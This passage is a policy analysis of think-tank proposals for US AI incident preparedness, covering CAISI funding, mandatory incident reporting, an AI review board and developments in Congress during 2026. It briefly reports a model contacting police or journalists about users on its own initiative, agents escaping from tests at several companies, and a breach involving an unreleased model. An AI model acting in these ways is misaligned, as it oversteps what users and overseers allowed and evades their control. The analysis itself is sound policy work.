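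Their evidence is the history of nuclear power. In the early 1970s, more than half of Americans supported building more reactors. By 1984, five years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, nearly two-thirds opposed it. Egan and Salvador cite a statistical analysis that associates the accident with a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide. After Chernobyl, countries were more than 90 percent less likely to build nuclear plants than before. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima, Japan halted its plans for new reactors and Germany shut down all 17 of its existing reactors.

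Three Mile Island supports the argument best because it killed nobody. Egan and colleagues later estimated that a world powered entirely by nuclear energy in 2024 would have had about 5,300 deaths from accidents and pollution, compared with 4.4 million if the same power had come from coal. If that is right, the reaction to the accident may have caused far more deaths than the accident itself. A similar reaction to AI could delay new medicines.

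But the nuclear record does not show that one accident can stop a technology by itself. American utilities were already canceling reactors before 1979, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. A reactor also takes years to build and needs a license, whereas people can keep using an AI model they have downloaded. Data centers are more like reactors in this respect, so a backlash could prevent new ones without stopping the use of AI.

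Public opinion can also change without a disaster. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites an NBC exit poll from that month's midterm elections in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice, though no AI accident had killed people on the scale of Chernobyl. The poll combined AI with data centers, so it can't show how many of these voters feared dangerous AI systems and how many worried about, say, their electricity bills.

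In Futurism's *Blast Radius*, the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge makes a similar argument. He compares the danger to the Hindenburg disaster, which he says destroyed interest in airships. However, a company that relies on AI may have no substitute for it, whereas airship travelers could soon take airplanes.

In their full Just Security article, Egan and Salvador proposed a central system for recording AI incidents, similar to the tracking of cybersecurity breaches. They also wanted government and industry to write response plans together. Both ideas would be useful even if the public turned out to be more forgiving than they feared, because they could reduce the damage from incidents.

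### The diagnosis in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*

In November 2025, Egan, Michaels and Withers described AI risk as "a public problem in private hands". The federal government is responsible for national security and has expertise on nuclear and biological weapons, some of it secret. But private companies own almost 94 percent of the country's AI computing power and employ most of the people who understand the models.

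The government therefore relies on companies to tell it what is coming. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the body that later became CAISI test their models before release. Both companies later reported that this work had helped them find weaknesses in their jailbreak defenses. Other companies were less forthcoming. Google, for example, took three weeks after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro to publish a brief description of the model, and more than a month to publish a fuller safety evaluation.

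Egan and colleagues expected voluntary sharing to become less reliable because openness can hurt companies. Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4, when test prompts encouraged it to take initiative, often tried to report users' serious misconduct to the police or journalists. The company drew criticism for this, although later tests found similar behavior in competitors' models. Another developer reportedly received legal advice not to help the government test for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, since the results might expose it to lawsuits or regulation.

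Egan and colleagues call Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 a solid blueprint but consider it incomplete. Under the plan, CAISI is responsible for testing frontier models for national security risks, the Department of Homeland Security is to set up a center for sharing warnings about AI threats, and agencies are to update their instructions for handling cyber incidents. Egan and colleagues borrow Trump's phrase "smart rules" for what should follow.

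They found two main gaps. CAISI had a long list of duties and very little money. The plan helped officials share information but gave them no quick way to change policy if that information showed existing rules were dangerously inadequate.

### How the proposals would work

Egan and colleagues made nine recommendations, some with several parts, and grouped them under three abilities they thought the government needed: knowing what AI can do, changing policy quickly, and responding to incidents.

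As the lead agency, CAISI would coordinate the government's work on AI risks, while other agencies supplied experts on weapons, energy or health. Its tests of American models before release would also serve as an early warning. Once a frontier model can do something dangerous, cheaper and openly available models can usually do it soon afterward, so a test result would give officials some time to prepare hospitals or power companies.

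Egan and colleagues propose giving CAISI $59.2 million a year. Of this, $34.2 million would pay for 100 employees, including ten experts each on cyberattacks, biology and Communist Party influence in AI models. Another $20 million would go to contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million to computing power. They assume salaries of $190,000, close to the federal maximum. OpenAI was offering between $200,000 and $370,000, plus shares, for similar work, so CAISI would still have to recruit people willing to take a pay cut.

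**Information from developers.** Employees are often the first to notice that a safeguard has failed. Existing laws mainly protect those who report something illegal, but a company may ignore a serious danger without breaking any law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in May 2025, would also protect people who report a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety or national security. As of November 2025, the bill had not advanced beyond referral to committees.

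Egan and colleagues wanted the White House science office to prepare a plan for mandatory testing and information sharing in case the voluntary system failed. One possible tool was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry. Biden used it in 2023 to require reports from AI developers, and critics objected that he was stretching a defense law to regulate private companies in peacetime. The law's main powers lapsed in September 2025, and Congress had not renewed them when Egan and colleagues finished their research.

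**Faster policy.** A federal rule typically takes two to three years. In the 180 days between Trump ordering an AI plan and receiving it, the length of software tasks that AI models could complete nearly tripled. Egan and colleagues therefore proposed a permanent working group, led by the science office and the National Security Council, that would write "policy playbooks" for different threats. Each playbook would list the government's legal powers and the officials to notify. The group would also report to Congress every three months, at least at first.

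The report's survey of emergency powers shows why someone should check them before a crisis. The president can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act only against a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can order civilian federal agencies to disconnect a vulnerable system within days, but it can't give such orders to private companies in general. Neither power clearly fits an attack in which one American company's AI agents break into another American company.

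CISA already has playbooks for cyber incidents. Egan and colleagues wanted AI companies to help update them, and they wanted the government to define an "AI incident". The definition would separate attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and failures or misuse of AI that endanger essential services. Companies, agencies and nonprofits would then practice responding to incidents together. CISA had run two such exercises in 2024 and used the results in a guide to sharing information about AI threats.

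A new AI Security Review Board would investigate serious incidents and publish what it could. It would be modeled on the Cyber Safety Review Board, which examined how Chinese hackers got into US government email through Microsoft's cloud in 2023. That board found that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and that the company could have avoided the errors behind the breach. But its members worked part-time and could not compel companies to give evidence. They completed only three major investigations before the Trump administration dismissed them in early 2025. The new board would have full-time members and subpoena power.

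The Hugging Face breach is a good argument for such a board. OpenAI decided which dates outside researchers could study. A board with subpoena power could also have demanded the earlier records, and could have investigated even if OpenAI had refused to cooperate.

### The priorities of July 2026

In CNAS's commentary on the breach, Scanlon and Egan set out four priorities:

- **Alignment research.** Officials should bring AI companies together to work on it and assure them that good-faith cooperation would not violate antitrust law.
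- **Unreleased models.** The White House should extend the testing framework in Executive Order 14409 to powerful models that companies use only internally. In early 2026 these were about two months ahead of what the public could use.
- **Incident reports.** Companies should have to report serious incidents, including those involving internal models, and explain how they monitor their systems.
- **CAISI.** Congress should give it between $59 million and $100 million a year, the range that CNAS and two other think tanks had recommended.

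The third is the biggest change from November, when Egan and her coauthors had treated mandatory sharing as a fallback. The breach gave them a reason to move faster. Scanlon and Egan's demand for details about monitoring is also important, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. A law that covered only known incidents would reward companies that didn't look hard for them.

### Which proposals depend on a scenario

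Some of the proposals would be worthwhile even if the hazard behind them never appeared. The table includes earlier CNAS proposals for particular hazards.

| Hazard | Proposal | Useful without the hazard? |
|---|---|---|
| Financial collapse caused by AI trading | Study the use of AI in finance | Partly. Regulators should know what banks rely on, but the study is less urgent if AI trading is safe. |
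| AI accident that begins in China | Plan for it and make the United States more resilient | Yes, for resilience. Backup systems help in many disasters. |
| Biological attack with AI's help | Screen orders for synthetic DNA | Yes. An attacker might not need AI. |
| Biological attack with AI's help | Test models for dangerous biological knowledge | No. |
| Cyberattacks by AI agents | Raise security standards and practice responses | Yes. Human hackers exploit many of the same flaws. |
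| AI agents that escape control | Require incident reports and test internal models | Mostly no. |
| Nuclear crisis made worse by AI | Make satellites and military networks more resilient | Yes. An enemy could attack them without AI. |
| Chinese breakthrough in AGI | Hold an exercise on whether to intervene | No. |
| Public backlash after an AI disaster | Create a review board | Partly. It could also help companies learn from smaller failures. |

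The proposals marked "yes" are mostly ordinary security and emergency measures that officials had reasons to adopt long before ChatGPT. They are the easiest to defend, but the AI scenarios add little to the case for them beyond urgency. The proposals that depend on a scenario need better evidence, especially if they impose duties on companies. There is now such evidence for incident reporting, because agents have escaped from tests at several companies. The case for an exercise on a Chinese AGI breakthrough is much more speculative, though an exercise costs little to run.

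### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop. That figure is a maximum, because the text accompanying the spending law, which Federal Budget IQ quotes, provides "up to" $10 million. CNAS had asked for about six times as much. The UK is a much smaller country, but its AI Security Institute has about $88 million a year, nearly nine times CAISI's budget.

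Some members of Congress want to close the gap. In June, a House committee approved Obernolte's bill to put CAISI into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported, and Obernolte offered an amendment to raise CAISI's funding to $100 million. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported on November 24 that House Republicans hoped, before the new Congress met on January 3, to pass an AI bill with $100 million for each year from 2027 to 2029. Even if they succeed, Congress will probably have to provide the money separately, because a bill of this kind usually only authorizes spending.

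CAISI has also become less stable. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. His successor resigned after three months, TechNews reported in July in *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). By October the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and in November the center still had no permanent leader.

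Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, described a June order for CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models could do. Officials may still receive the results privately, which would serve part of CNAS's purpose. But outsiders can no longer judge how well CAISI does its job, and researchers lose a source of evidence. Remler's *Red Lines*, for example, relied heavily on CAISI's published tests of Chinese models.

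The White House has also come closer to running CAISI. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October that three senior CAISI officials would move there, after what a White House official described as coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics told AP that political appointees might change or suppress unwelcome findings. Others thought being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. The move doesn't quite fit Egan and colleagues' proposal to make CAISI the lead agency, because the White House would be directing the people who were supposed to advise it.

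Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, provides for a framework under which developers can give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models, and still described the approach as voluntary in mid-November. This limits Scanlon and Egan's proposal, because White House guidance could invite companies to submit internal models but probably could not require them to.

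A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10 would go further by requiring developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review each model, with a possible 30-day extension, and could recommend safeguards that the developer would generally have to adopt. Egan and colleagues wanted the government to prepare for similar mandatory testing, but with CAISI at the center of the system.

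Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on June 25, 2026, and Scanlon and Egan endorsed it a month later. Congress has not passed the bill, so it will expire when the new Congress begins in January. The idea has other supporters, though. Lau and colleagues reported on December 1 that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting a broader AI bill to expand incident reporting. Moran also became a co-chair of a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, whose members plan to investigate the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on how to respond. Unlike the committees that Democrats will control from January, the caucus has no power to demand documents.

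On September 29, Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The auditors resemble the independent experts that Scanlon and Egan wanted companies to let in, but auditors whom a company chooses and pays may be reluctant to criticize it. The accord is also no substitute for a legal duty to tell the government about an incident.

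None of this shows that CNAS caused these events. Moran introduced his bill before Scanlon and Egan wrote about it, Obernolte's figure for CAISI is higher than the one CNAS calculated, and OpenAI and other think tanks had also asked for more funding. After the breach, Obernolte cited the attack itself as a reason to support CAISI.

### The burden on companies

Egan and colleagues take the danger of overregulation seriously and cite Europe as a warning. European organizations contributed to just under a fifth of notable AI models in 2021 but only 5.2 percent in 2024. The EU's AI Act can't explain most of that fall, because it took effect only in August 2024. Older laws on privacy and online platforms may have contributed. Egan and colleagues acknowledge that regulation is only one cause. Europe also has less investment and loses researchers to better-paid American jobs.

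They offer aviation as the opposite case. In the 1920s, American airlines wanted federal safety rules because passengers were afraid to fly. They admit the comparison has limits, since an AI failure may be harder to see than a plane crash. Making flying as safe as it is today also took decades of work on accidents, so rules alone would not have won passengers over.

The burden depends on the rule. A large developer that already reports serious incidents to California, under a law the state passed in 2025, would spend little more to send the same report to the federal government. A review before release is a greater burden. Under Gottheimer and Lawler's bill it could take 60 days, which is a long time when companies release new models every few months. But the developer could continue its research during the review, so a 60-day delay in release would not reduce its technical lead over Chinese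 companies by 60 days.

The July breach also exposes a weakness in pre-release reviews, because an unreleased model can do damage before government testers see it. Extending reviews to internal models would address this but interfere more with research, especially if developers had to wait for permission before each experiment. Reports on how companies confine and monitor their systems would be a less intrusive way to start.

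Companies object most strongly to having to follow different rules in every state. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House proposal to temporarily override state AI laws. Egan and colleagues warn against overriding state laws without strong federal rules to replace them. If Congress blocked California's law without requiring incident reporting, the public could know less about AI failures than it does now.

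### Relying on companies to disclose

A voluntary system works best with companies that are already careful. OpenAI and Anthropic have let CAISI test their models for years, but the government may learn least from a developer that has cut its safety staff or is desperate to catch up. Egan and colleagues' whistleblower proposal is partly a response to this problem. An employee who can speak safely gives the government a second source of information, and executives who know this have less reason to hide a problem.

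Mandatory reports would help, but someone also has to act on them. In Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, makes this point about the agency. CISA brought competing technology companies together to share threat information, in the same program that ran the AI exercises. She thinks the effort lacked "cadence and consequence", and wants an AI risks council whose weekly assessment would go to a senior White House official. Egan and colleagues would send Congress a report every three months, which may be often enough for writing laws but is too slow for responding to an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which was over within days.

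### Small proposals for large catastrophes

CNAS describes pandemics, financial collapse and nuclear war, and proposes $59.2 million in funding, a working group and some exercises. Measures this cheap are worth the money if they make such a crisis even slightly less likely. A clear warning that led one company to fix a dangerous model might be enough to justify the cost.

The more serious problem is that, under the current framework, a developer can ignore a warning. If CAISI found that a new model could help a novice make a pathogen, it could tell the developer and the White House, and the developer could still release the model. Egan and colleagues criticized the Action Plan for leaving out what happens after a warning, but their own main answer is to prepare playbooks that list the government's existing powers. If those powers are too weak, a playbook will only help officials find that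 out sooner.

Their backup plan is much stronger. It would bar developers from deploying a model with dangerous capabilities until they had shown that its safeguards were adequate. This would be a form of licensing, although they present their approach as light regulation. It is also the part of their work that best matches the catastrophes CNAS describes. They do not specify how much evidence of failure would trigger it. By July 2026, Scanlon and Egan thought there was enough evidence to require reports, but they did not call for mandatory approval before release.

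Better information also does little for people once a catastrophe is underway. They would need hospitals with spare beds, power companies that can work without their computers, and banks that can still pay out cash. The primer's call for resilience covers such measures in principle, but *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* is mostly about what officials should know and how they should coordinate. Agencies such as CISA would do much of the practical work. Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA in November, roughly 45 times what CNAS wants for CAISI. Modestly improving how CISA helps hospitals and water companies prepare could therefore matter as much as a much larger CAISI, and it would protect them from attackers who don't use AI.
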